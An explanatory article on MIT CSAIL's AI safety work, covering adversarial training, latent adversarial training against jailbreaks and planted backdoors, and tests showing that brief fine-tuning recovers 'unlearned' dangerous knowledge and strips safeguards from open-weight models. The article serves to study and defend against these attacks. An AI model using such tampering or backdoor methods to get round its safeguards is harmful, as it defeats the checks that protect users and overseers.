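# MIT CSAIL and its research on AI safety, robustness and interpretability

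## What is CSAIL, and who there works on AI safety?

The Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) is the largest research laboratory on the campus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It took its present form in 2003, and its members work on subjects ranging from operating systems to computational biology and robots. A small part of their work is on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm through failure, misuse or goals that nobody intended. Roughly ten research groups do this work, and their leaders choose their own problems, as CSAIL has no safety division.

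### The basic terms

Nearly all of this research concerns neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made up of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum, very often one that turns negative sums into zero. For example, a unit that uses this rule and has inputs 2 and 3 outputs 1.6 if its weights are 0.5 and 0.2. If the weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. The weights normally stay the same while the network is in use, but the intermediate values that the units produce, called activations, change with every input.

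Training sets a neural network's weights. A program runs examples through the network, measures the error as a single number, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that number, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce a whole answer. To turn a language model into a chatbot, companies fine-tune it on sample conversations, and often also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer.

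A large model has billions of weights, none of them written by hand, so even its makers cannot tell what it will do by reading them. Three fields of study start from this difficulty. Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone deliberately alters its inputs or weights. The classic failure is the adversarial example, such as a photograph of a cat with a few pixel values changed slightly so that a model labels it a truck. Interpretability is the study of what a network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Alignment means making an AI system act according to the goals and values of the people it serves or affects. Success in one field does not bring success in the others, since a model could resist every attempt to fool it and still pursue the wrong goal.

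### From Project MAC to CSAIL

CSAIL grew out of Project MAC, which MIT launched on 1 July 1963 with $2 million from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The project's main achievement was time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. It also included an AI group under Marvin Minsky, whose members wanted to build machines that could see, handle objects and use language. At the end of the 1960s, Minsky wanted more office space than the project's director would give him. He realized that he would be entitled to it if he had his own laboratory, and the AI Lab became separate in 1970. Project MAC was renamed the Laboratory for Computer Science in 1976, and MIT merged the two laboratories to form CSAIL on 1 July 2003.

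The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the last head of the AI Lab, directed the merged laboratory until 2007. Victor Zue then led it until 2011 and Anant Agarwal until 2012, when the roboticist Daniela Rus took over. She was still director on 30 July 2026, according to *Daniela Rus receives Bavarian Minister-President's High-Tech Prize* (Gordon and Shipps, 2026). By February 2020 CSAIL had moved from MIT's School of Engineering into the new Schwarzman College of Computing, though it also reports to the university's vice president for research.

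People at MIT were arguing about what AI could and should do long before anyone spoke of AI safety. Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy there in the 1960s, compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that human skill depends on having a body and being in a situation, and that no list of explicit rules will capture it. His objection was to programs built from such rules, and most of the systems that later succeeded were of another kind. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, and his colleague Seymour Papert answered Dreyfus with a long memo on his "fallacies". Minsky and Papert did not champion neural networks, however, and their 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot compute some quite simple functions. Joseph Weizenbaum,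 an MIT computer scientist, wrote a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's sentences back into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people ought not to hand some jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, to a computer even if it could do them, so technical progress does not refute his objection.

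### Who studies what

A professor or research scientist at CSAIL generally raises the group's money, recruits its students and decides what it works on. The director can start initiatives and court sponsors, but she does not set a research agenda in the way a company's chief scientist might. A "CSAIL position" on AI safety therefore does not exist, and members disagree in public about how much the risks matter. The groups closest to the subject are these:

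| Group or field | Led by | Question studied |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Alignment Group | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | How can AI systems be made to do what people intend, and how can outsiders check? |
| Language and Intelligence Group | Jacob Andreas | What do language models represent about the world and about their users? |
| Madry Lab | Aleksander Madry | Why do models fail under attack, and how do training data shape their behaviour? |
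| Computer vision groups | Antonio Torralba; Phillip Isola | What do networks learn from images? |
| Cryptography | Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and others | What can anyone prove about a model they do not trust? |
| FutureTech | Neil Thompson | Where is computing heading, and what risks and economic effects come with AI? |
| Machine learning | Tommi Jaakkola | Can a model give reasons for its predictions? |
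| Computational Cognitive Science | Joshua Tenenbaum | What do people do that deep learning does not? |
| Clinical Machine Learning | David Sontag | When should a doctor rely on a model? |
| Internet Policy Research Initiative | Daniel Weitzner | What rules should govern data, encryption and automated decisions? |

Several of these people would probably not call themselves safety researchers. Jaakkola's best-known contribution to this area, made with Tao Lei and Regina Barzilay in 2016, was a model with two parts. One part selects a few phrases from a text, and the other makes its prediction from those phrases alone, so they serve as the stated reason for the prediction. The prediction can still depend on the phrases in a way no human would accept, a weakness that came up in later work on such models. In 2020, Sontag and Hussein Mozannar studied how to train a model that either makes a prediction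 or passes the case to an expert, taking into account which cases that expert tends to get right.

Tenenbaum's criticism is broader. In 2016 he, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and Samuel Gershman argued that the neural networks of the day recognised patterns without building models of how the world works, and needed far too much experience as a result. One of their examples was a network that had practised an Atari game for about 924 hours, compared with two hours for the human players. That comparison is now of little use for judging current systems, but the question of how much structure a designer should build into a learning machine is still open.

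Weitzner, a former White House adviser on internet policy, founded the Internet Policy Research Initiative to bring engineers into debates that lawyers and officials usually hold without them. Its work follows the model of *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 report in which he and fourteen other specialists explained why giving the police guaranteed access to encrypted messages would make everyone's messages less secure. The initiative has since begun to study AI too, including what a company must be able to show when someone challenges an automated decision.

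### Rus, liquid networks and Liquid AI

Rus talks about AI mostly as a roboticist, and more hopefully than many people in AI safety do. "It's not a battle between humans and machines," she told Gordon and Shipps in July 2026. She sees the two as one system that can solve problems neither could solve alone, and thinks machines should take over work that people do not want. She also takes the risks seriously. Her 2024 book, *The Mind's Mirror*, has "risk" in its subtitle, and she co-founded Themis AI, which sells methods for estimating how uncertain a model is. Her recurring argument, though, is that the field should judge progress in AI design by efficiency, adaptability and how easily people can inspect a system, as well as by model size.

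Liquid neural networks are her main technical case for this. She developed them with Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini and Radu Grosu, taking the nervous system of a millimetre-long worm as the inspiration. In an ordinary network a unit computes its activation in one step. In a liquid network the activation $x$ changes continuously over time, following the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left[\frac{1}{\tau} + f(x, I)\right]x + f(x, I)\,A$$

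Here $I$ is the current input, $f$ is a small neural network with trained weights, and $\tau$ and $A$ are constants that training also sets. The term in brackets determines how fast the unit's past state decays. Because that term contains $f$, the rate of decay changes with the input, which is what "liquid" refers to. The effective time constant is $\tau/(1+\tau f)$, whereas in an older design it would be $\tau$.

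Gordon and Shipps, who both work for CSAIL, write that liquid networks can steer a vehicle through an unfamiliar environment with as few as 19 control neurons, an efficiency they say conventional designs cannot approach. The figure comes from a 2020 driving experiment and excludes the conventional image-processing network that first reduced the camera picture to 32 features. The 19 neurons turned those features into a steering command. The small controller is still easier to inspect, since a person can look at the 19 activations one by one and see which respond to the edge of the road. In a 2023 drone experiment, liquid networks trained on flights in one setting coped well with other seasons and surroundings. Neither experiment shows robustness in the sense used in this research, because changed scenery is a milder test than an attacker who searches for the worst possible input.

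Rus, Hasani, Amini and Lechner founded the company Liquid AI based on this work, to build models that can run on devices with limited hardware. The chipmaker AMD led a $250 million investment in the company in December 2024. Rus therefore has a commercial interest in the view that small, efficient models are the better path, though that is no reason to dismiss it. The company has since moved away from the original equation. Its LFM2 language models of 2025 combine short convolutions with attention, two standard components of modern networks, so the worm-inspired results may not apply to them.

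### Money and its frictions

Much of CSAIL's money comes from government agencies and companies. CSAIL Alliances, the laboratory's industry arm, connects firms with CSAIL researchers, students and startups, and runs joint research programmes in areas such as finance and data. Larger sponsors have set up their own centres. In 2015 Toyota committed $25 million over five years to a joint centre at CSAIL, directed by Rus, that aimed to make cars safer. In 2017 IBM pledged $240 million over ten years for the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which serves the whole university and had Torralba as an early director. In 2019 the US Air Force agreed to spend about $15 million a year on an AI accelerator at MIT, in which CSAIL members take part alongside other departments and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

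One such arrangement was a five-year collaboration with iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company, which CSAIL began in 2018. In 2019 the US government imposed trade sanctions on iFlytek, alleging that its technology played a part in surveillance and human rights abuses in Xinjiang. MIT announced a review of its dealings with sanctioned firms that October, and by April 2020 it had ended the agreement, about three years early. The timing suggests that the sanctions led MIT to consider a risk it could have considered when it signed, since speech recognition has obvious uses in surveillance.

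A few months later, CSAIL researchers withdrew a dataset of their own, 80 Million Tiny Images. Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman had built it in the 2000s by entering more than 50,000 nouns from WordNet, a lexical database, into internet search engines and shrinking the resulting images to 32 by 32 pixels. In June 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that the nouns included racist and misogynist slurs, with thousands of pictures filed under them. A model trained on such data can learn to apply the slurs to people. The three makers took the dataset offline and asked others to delete their copies. They decided against cleaning it because there were too many images to check by hand and the images were too small for people to recognise offensive content reliably. However, CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 labelled pictures that researchers in Toronto had drawn from the same collection, remained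 a standard test for robustness research after the withdrawal, including at CSAIL.

### The people who moved

Aleksander Madry (Mądry in Polish) has moved between university and industry more than anyone else in the table. At MIT he became known for adversarial training, which means training a model on the altered inputs researchers can find that it handles worst. He also helped lead the AI Policy Forum, a Schwarzman College project that tried to turn broad principles about AI into advice governments and companies could use. In March 2023 he testified before a US House subcommittee and urged its members not to leave the direction of AI to large technology companies. He also pointed to an emerging supply chain in which a few firms build general models and many other products depend on them.

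Later that year Mądry took leave from MIT to join one of those firms, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He led its new Preparedness team, whose job was to test models for catastrophic risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In May 2024 the company also put him on its Safety and Security Committee. Two months later he stopped leading Preparedness. The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* described this as a removal, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as a new assignment. In a statement carried by Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, Altman said that Mądry was working on a "very important research project" and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over Preparedness. The new role concerned AI reasoning, with safety as a related part of the job, according to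 Fortune (2025).

Madry resigned from OpenAI in May 2026, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). He planned a venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which summarizes a report in The Verge. On 23 October, La Nación reported that he was going back to OpenAI to work with Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. This time he would work on the dangers of AI, according to Money.pl's *Polak wraca do giganta AI. "To czas daleko idącej ostrożności"* (2026). He had returned by 8 November, and Wirtualna Polska's *Prof. Mądry o sztucznej inteligencji. "Żarty się skończyły"* (2026) described his task as looking after the safety of the most powerful models.

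The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded his old team in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Others left CSAIL for universities or nonprofits. As a doctoral student with Torralba, David Bau helped create early tools for describing what single neurons respond to. He now runs a laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston. Sarah Schwettmann, a CSAIL research scientist who worked on automating such descriptions, co-founded Transluce in 2024, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Stephen Casper, who worked on how outsiders can audit AI as a student in Hadfield-Menell's group, has gone to Harvard. All three continued the research they had begun at CSAIL, often with former colleagues, and newspapers and press releases do not always identify correctly which institution a result came from.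 Bau's work at Northeastern, for instance, is also CSAIL work only if a CSAIL member coauthored it.

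## Can a model be trained to withstand deliberate attack?

### Why small changes add up

A picture in CIFAR-10 is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. The simplest kind of classifier is linear. Its score is a single weighted sum of these numbers, and it answers, say, "cat" if the score is above zero and "truck" if it is below. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its full range, which is hard to see. If the attacker lowers the values with positive weights and raises the others, every change pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

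$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

The model now classifies a cat image that had a score of 0.9 as a truck. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.02. Deep networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly over such short distances. The attacker can find the worst direction by calculating the gradient, as training does, but for the pixels instead of the weights.

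In 2017 LabSix, a group run by MIT students, 3D-printed a turtle that a standard Google image classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle. Some researchers had hoped that changes of angle and lighting would make such attacks harmless outside the computer. Anish Athalye, a member of LabSix, then tested nine new defences with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley. They reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, without removing the adversarial examples themselves. They broke six of these seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences used adversarial training.

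### Adversarial training

Madry's lab gave adversarial training its standard form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the error. The change $\delta$ may alter each colour value by at most $\varepsilon$. Ordinary training minimises the average error on unaltered images, whereas this version minimises the average of the worst error an attacker could cause on each image within that limit.

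Each round of training has two parts. The inner search starts from a random point near the image and takes a few small steps in the direction that raises the error, returning to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. The lab used seven steps for CIFAR-10. The outer update then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. With seven search steps per update, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as it would without the search.

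If the true maximum error is small, no permitted change fools the network, but the search might miss that maximum. To see how likely that was, the lab restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images. The final errors clustered tightly, with no outliers. The lab conjectured, without proof, that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

With ordinary training, the lab's larger CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under the strongest attack the lab tried. Network size mattered a great deal, and small networks trained this way sometimes gave the same answer for every image. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran a standard set of stronger attacks on the lab's model. It still scored about 44%, while many other defences in their tests lost much more accuracy.

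Progress since then has been slow. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under attack at the same limit, and about 94% on unaltered images, using far more computing power and large amounts of synthetic data. They estimated that people would get only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some no longer clearly show the original object. Seven years of work had roughly halved the failures, on tiny pictures and against one narrow kind of change. The training does not guarantee protection against changes outside the chosen limit, and Madry's lab showed that slightly rotating or shifting a picture could fool a classifier.

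### Fragile patterns that really predict

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), also from Madry's lab, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Much earlier work had treated adversarial examples as accidents, caused by too little data or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

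They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards the first property and ignores the second.

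The researchers' main experiment used deliberately wrong labels. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a new label at random, then altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it that label. A picture labelled "truck" might still look like a cat to any person. They trained a fresh network only on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of trucks.

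A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence. The new label followed a fixed rule, so all cats, for example, got the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible shapes would do well in training but fail the test, because it would have learned the wrong label for each shape. The trained network still scored 43.7%. The theory also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another trained separately. Both networks have presumably learned the same fragile patterns.

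The online journal *Distill* published a discussion of the paper later in 2019. The strongest objection came from Preetum Nakkiran, who showed that some adversarial examples are just bugs by constructing ones that did not fool other networks and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that their argument needed only that useful fragile patterns exist, since a network will use them unless its training discourages it. That seems right, though it is a weaker claim than the one in their title. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a little robust information leaks into the randomly relabelled images, but the leak was small and cannot explain the second version, where robust information hurts accuracy.

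It is less clear what these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, suggests that they may be real information about the world that human eyesight is too coarse to pick up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead proposes that adversarial examples arise because networks pack more features into their activations than they have units, which makes the features interfere with one another.

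Madry's lab also used adversarial changes to protect photos. Its PhotoGuard (2023) alters a photo almost invisibly so that AI image editors produce poor results from it. Robert Hönig and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple processing could defeat several similar tools for protecting artists' work. Nobody can update the protection on copies already online.

### From inputs to activations

The inner search is harder for language models. A limit on pixel changes is easy to write down, but nobody can list all the prompts that might lead a chatbot to misbehave. A model may also contain a backdoor, or trojan, a behaviour that someone planted during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Developers who do not know the trigger cannot use it in adversarial training.

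Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at CSAIL tried moving the attack inside the network. In latent adversarial training, the search alters activations and leaves the input alone. If $f$ stands for the early layers of a network and $g$ for the rest, the two methods differ only in where $\delta$ goes:

$$\text{input: } \min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big) \qquad \text{latent: } \min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

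Others had used latent adversarial training on image models to resist ordinary pixel attacks. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wanted to protect against failures that developers had not thought of. They reasoned that activations represent concepts more compactly than pixels or words do, so a search among activations might set off a bad behaviour without finding the input that triggers it.

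They planted eight trojans in an image classifier, trained it further on clean images with each method, and tested it with 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They compared the methods on the whole trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. The latent method improved results 68% more than input training did, both against the new attacks and against trojans triggered by a patch. Against trojans triggered by a natural object, it improved them only 1.5% more. On a text classifier the advantage was about 1%. On Llama 2, a small chatbot from Meta, the latent method removed trojans better with one dataset, but ordinary adversarial training did better with another. In some runs, both methods left a trojan more firmly in place than before, which is a serious drawback if nobody knows it is there.

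A second project searched for activations that would make the model produce a particular harmful answer $\tilde{y}$, rather than just any error, and then trained the model to give the harmless answer anyway. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this on three problems in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The lead authors came from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and Casper and Hadfield-Menell supervised them.

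The first problem was jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get round a chatbot's refusals. The attack that worked best on the original Llama 3 model succeeded 48.8% of the time. Ordinary refusal training cut this to 13.5%, and adding attacks on the model's internal numerical values during training cut it to 6.8%. However, the training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method mostly equalled or beat an earlier form of adversarial training that searched for harmful text, and it used about one thirty-sixth of the computing time.

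The second problem was backdoors. The team took five models in which other researchers had planted triggers, and assumed that a defender knew roughly what the bad behaviour was but not what triggered it. Standard fine-tuning had little effect, and in one case strengthened the backdoor. Adding latent attacks to the fine-tuning greatly reduced the harmful behaviour in all five models.

A method that succeeds on five known backdoors may still fail on others. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give some kinds of model backdoors that no efficient test will detect. In 2024 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. If the true answers follow a simple enough rule, such as one close to a linear function,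 a user can work out the answer for one input from the model's outputs at several random points, which are unlikely to contain the trigger. Nobody knows of such a rule for the tasks people give to chatbots, so the proof does not yet help there.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge?

The third problem was unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses a particular piece of knowledge or ability. A model that has truly lost its knowledge of dangerous biology would be safe even if someone got past its refusals, but it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

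An early example was "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft had fine-tuned to forget the novels. By their own measure, which scored how well the model continued Harry Potter passages, its familiarity with the books had fallen by 77%. Another team supervised by Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested the model in other ways in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The forgetting carried over to Spanish and Russian, a point in the method's favour. But the model answered trivia questions about the books about as well as the original model, and slightly better when it had to give short answers. Simple classifiers could read the correct answers to easy questions from its activations as accurately as before. It had also lost some knowledge of related subjects, such as English mythology. The fine-tuning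 had mostly taught it to avoid Harry Potter's vocabulary, which is what the original measure detected.

To test for dangerous knowledge, researchers commonly use a set of multiple-choice biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues found that brief retraining on two examples restored much of what models had unlearned. On average, it closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model, or 59.9% if the unlearning had included latent attacks. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), an outside test of two unlearning methods, reported that retraining on even harmless data can restore the lost knowledge.

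The largest of these tests came in 2025. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, led from the University of Maryland with Casper and Hadfield-Menell among the authors, ran 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 that had been through eight unlearning methods. Five of the attacks changed only the input, and six were tampering, meaning that they changed weights or activations. The table gives the results for four of the methods, where guessing would score 25%:

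| Version of Llama 3 | Biology score | Biology score after the most effective tampering | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting, which scrambles the activations that harmful text produces | 26% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU, which pushes those activations towards a random pattern | 26% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 64% | 0.71 |
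| TAR, which rehearses tampering during training | 28% | 36% | 0.12 |

Every method that left the model useful failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning, and some failed after one. TAR was the most resistant, but its models could barely write fluent text. Latent adversarial training did not help RMU here, although it had in the group's 2024 experiments. The two studies used different models and settings, so the new result does not refute the earlier one, but it does show that the benefit is not universal.

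Che and colleagues also found that tampering can help test models whose weights are secret. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best attack through the input. It also recovered at least as much as secret attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on 60 of the 65. An evaluator who can modify a model therefore gets a more cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might bring out, which is one argument for giving auditors white-box access.

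Later reviews mostly agree. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that unlearning and ordinary safety training both mainly hide knowledge instead of removing it. How quickly the knowledge returns depends on the method and the new training data. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), methods that push a model's outputs away from the unwanted text are generally better at resisting retraining on the same subject, while methods that scramble activations are better at resisting retraining on other subjects.

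### Safeguards for models that anyone can modify

A company that keeps its weights secret can monitor how people use its model and block some requests. The maker of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it, so any safeguard has to be built into the weights and survive tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), a project led from the University of Waterloo with Casper as a CSAIL coauthor, compared such safeguards. According to the paper, developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best result in outside tests is only several hundred.

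Their benchmark tests 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks, trying many settings for each attack. It scores the answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a full and convincing answer. An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, because a model that answers everything with nonsense is of little use to an attacker. At least one attack scored above 0.74 on every model, including five versions of Llama 3 with extra defences such as latent adversarial training. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 45% to 18%, even before any attack. Most of the models were small, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were just as easy to alter.

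Defences did better against a weaker attacker, who could fine-tune for at most 64 steps with only 2% harmful data. In the best case, careful tuning of one defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could keep someone from removing a safeguard by accident, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

The most promising approach, which Hossain and colleagues did not test, is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text filtered to remove material about dangerous biology. The work came from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, which the paper lists as Casper's affiliation. The Algorithmic Alignment Group does not include the paper in its list of publications, but the work continues the CSAIL research and uses latent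 adversarial training as one of the methods for comparison.

The filter first flagged documents with at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, and a small language model could then check those documents and let harmless ones through. The strictest version skipped this check and discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the team saw no loss of ability in other subjects. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid those methods, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

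The filtered models could still use dangerous facts that someone put in the prompt, or that a search tool might supply. Scrambling the relevant activations as well made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied facts together. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. For instance, models that other researchers had trained without toxic text were no more consistently resistant to tampering than unfiltered ones. An attacker with the computers and skill to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can also run 10,000 without much more difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the greater obstacle, because the harmless biology material and the related test sets cost their makers over $200,000.

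## How far can researchers see what a model has learned?

The unlearning tests showed that a model can stop producing text about a subject while its activations still contain knowledge of it. Testing only the outputs will not detect this, so interpretability researchers look inside the network. CSAIL's best-known work of this kind began with single units, usually called neurons.

### Describing single neurons

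Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled the neurons of image classifiers automatically. They assembled pictures in which people had marked more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and dogs. For each neuron, a program found the activation level that the neuron exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures. It then compared the regions above that level with the regions people had marked for each concept. The score is the area the two share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

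$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the region of picture $x$ where neuron $k$ is strongly active, and $L_c(x)$ is the region that shows concept $c$. Suppose a neuron is active on 200 pixels and the concept covers 300, with 100 pixels in common. Together they cover 400 pixels, so the score is 100/400 = 0.25. The team called a neuron a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since 20 shared pixels would be enough in this example. However, other thresholds did not change how the networks ranked.

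The team also asked people to judge the labels, using only neurons that people could interpret. These judges accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of human-written labels in the deepest layer tested, compared with 37% and 82% in the first layer.

A further experiment tested whether single neurons match concepts better than random combinations of neurons do. The team mixed the activations of a layer's 256 neurons by a random rotation, which loses no information because the next layer can undo it. The network classified pictures exactly as well as before, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had apparently lined up some concepts with individual neurons, even though this wasn't necessary for the network's accuracy.

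A fixed list of concepts limits what the method can find. It cannot include, for example, the fragile patterns invisible to people that Madry's lab found classifiers using. Evan Hernandez and colleagues at CSAIL replaced the list with written descriptions in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Their system, MILAN, starts from the 15 images that activate a neuron most. The team collected three human descriptions for each of about 20,000 neurons and trained one model to describe such sets of images, and another to estimate how common a description is in general. MILAN picks the description $d$ with the highest value of

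$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of images. The second term counts against vague phrases that would fit almost any neuron.

The descriptions had practical uses. MILAN found 213 face neurons in a group of ordinary image classifiers, and 142 in matching classifiers trained on pictures with blurred faces. Some of those 142 responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces, so blurring had not kept such categories out of the models. In another test, the team trained a classifier on pictures that often had the correct label written in a corner. Its accuracy was 69.9% on ordinary pictures but 58.8% when the written label was random. Deleting 13 neurons that MILAN described as responding to text recovered 4.9 percentage points, or 3.1 if the team did not use the misleading pictures to decide when to stop deleting.

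MILAN also made plain mistakes, such as describing a neuron that responded to food, instruments, and yellow and green animals as "noodle dishes". *CoSy* (2024), an outside comparison of such methods, criticises MILAN's dependence on one hand-labelled dataset. A more basic weakness is that 15 images can suggest what a neuron responds to, but ruling out other explanations takes experiments.

### Agents that run experiments

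Nobody knows the true description of most neurons in real models, so it is hard to score a tool that describes them. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using over 2,000 functions written with known rules. An AI system can try inputs and see the outputs, and must then describe the rule. One function returns the capital of any country outside South America and "undefined" for countries in South America.

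The best system was an agent built on GPT-4 that chose its own inputs. It failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it missed a small region where the rule changed. It also searched too narrowly, tending to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which are no help in describing a function that responds only to spiders. The agent succeeded on 56% of functions of this type, and on 89% when the researchers gave it some example words to start with. GPT-4 also scored 89% when it was given the examples but couldn't experiment.

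The same group then built MAIA, an agent for studying image models, described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024). MAIA uses GPT-4V, a model that handles text and images, to write short programs that call its tools. It usually begins with the images that activate a neuron most. If they all contain bow ties, MAIA can test whether the neuron responds to bow ties by generating pictures of a pet and a child wearing them, then editing the pictures to replace the tie with a plain shirt. If the activation stays high without the tie, MAIA looks for another explanation. It can also use a separate copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, to describe the pictures.

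The group tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to human experts' in 53%, though the experts described only a quarter of the neurons. MAIA also helped repair a dog classifier that had learned to rely on backgrounds. It picked 22 neurons that seemed to respond to the breed itself, and training a new final step on only those neurons raised accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds from 73.1% to 83.7%. When a standard statistical method chose 22 neurons using the same data, accuracy reached 75.7%.

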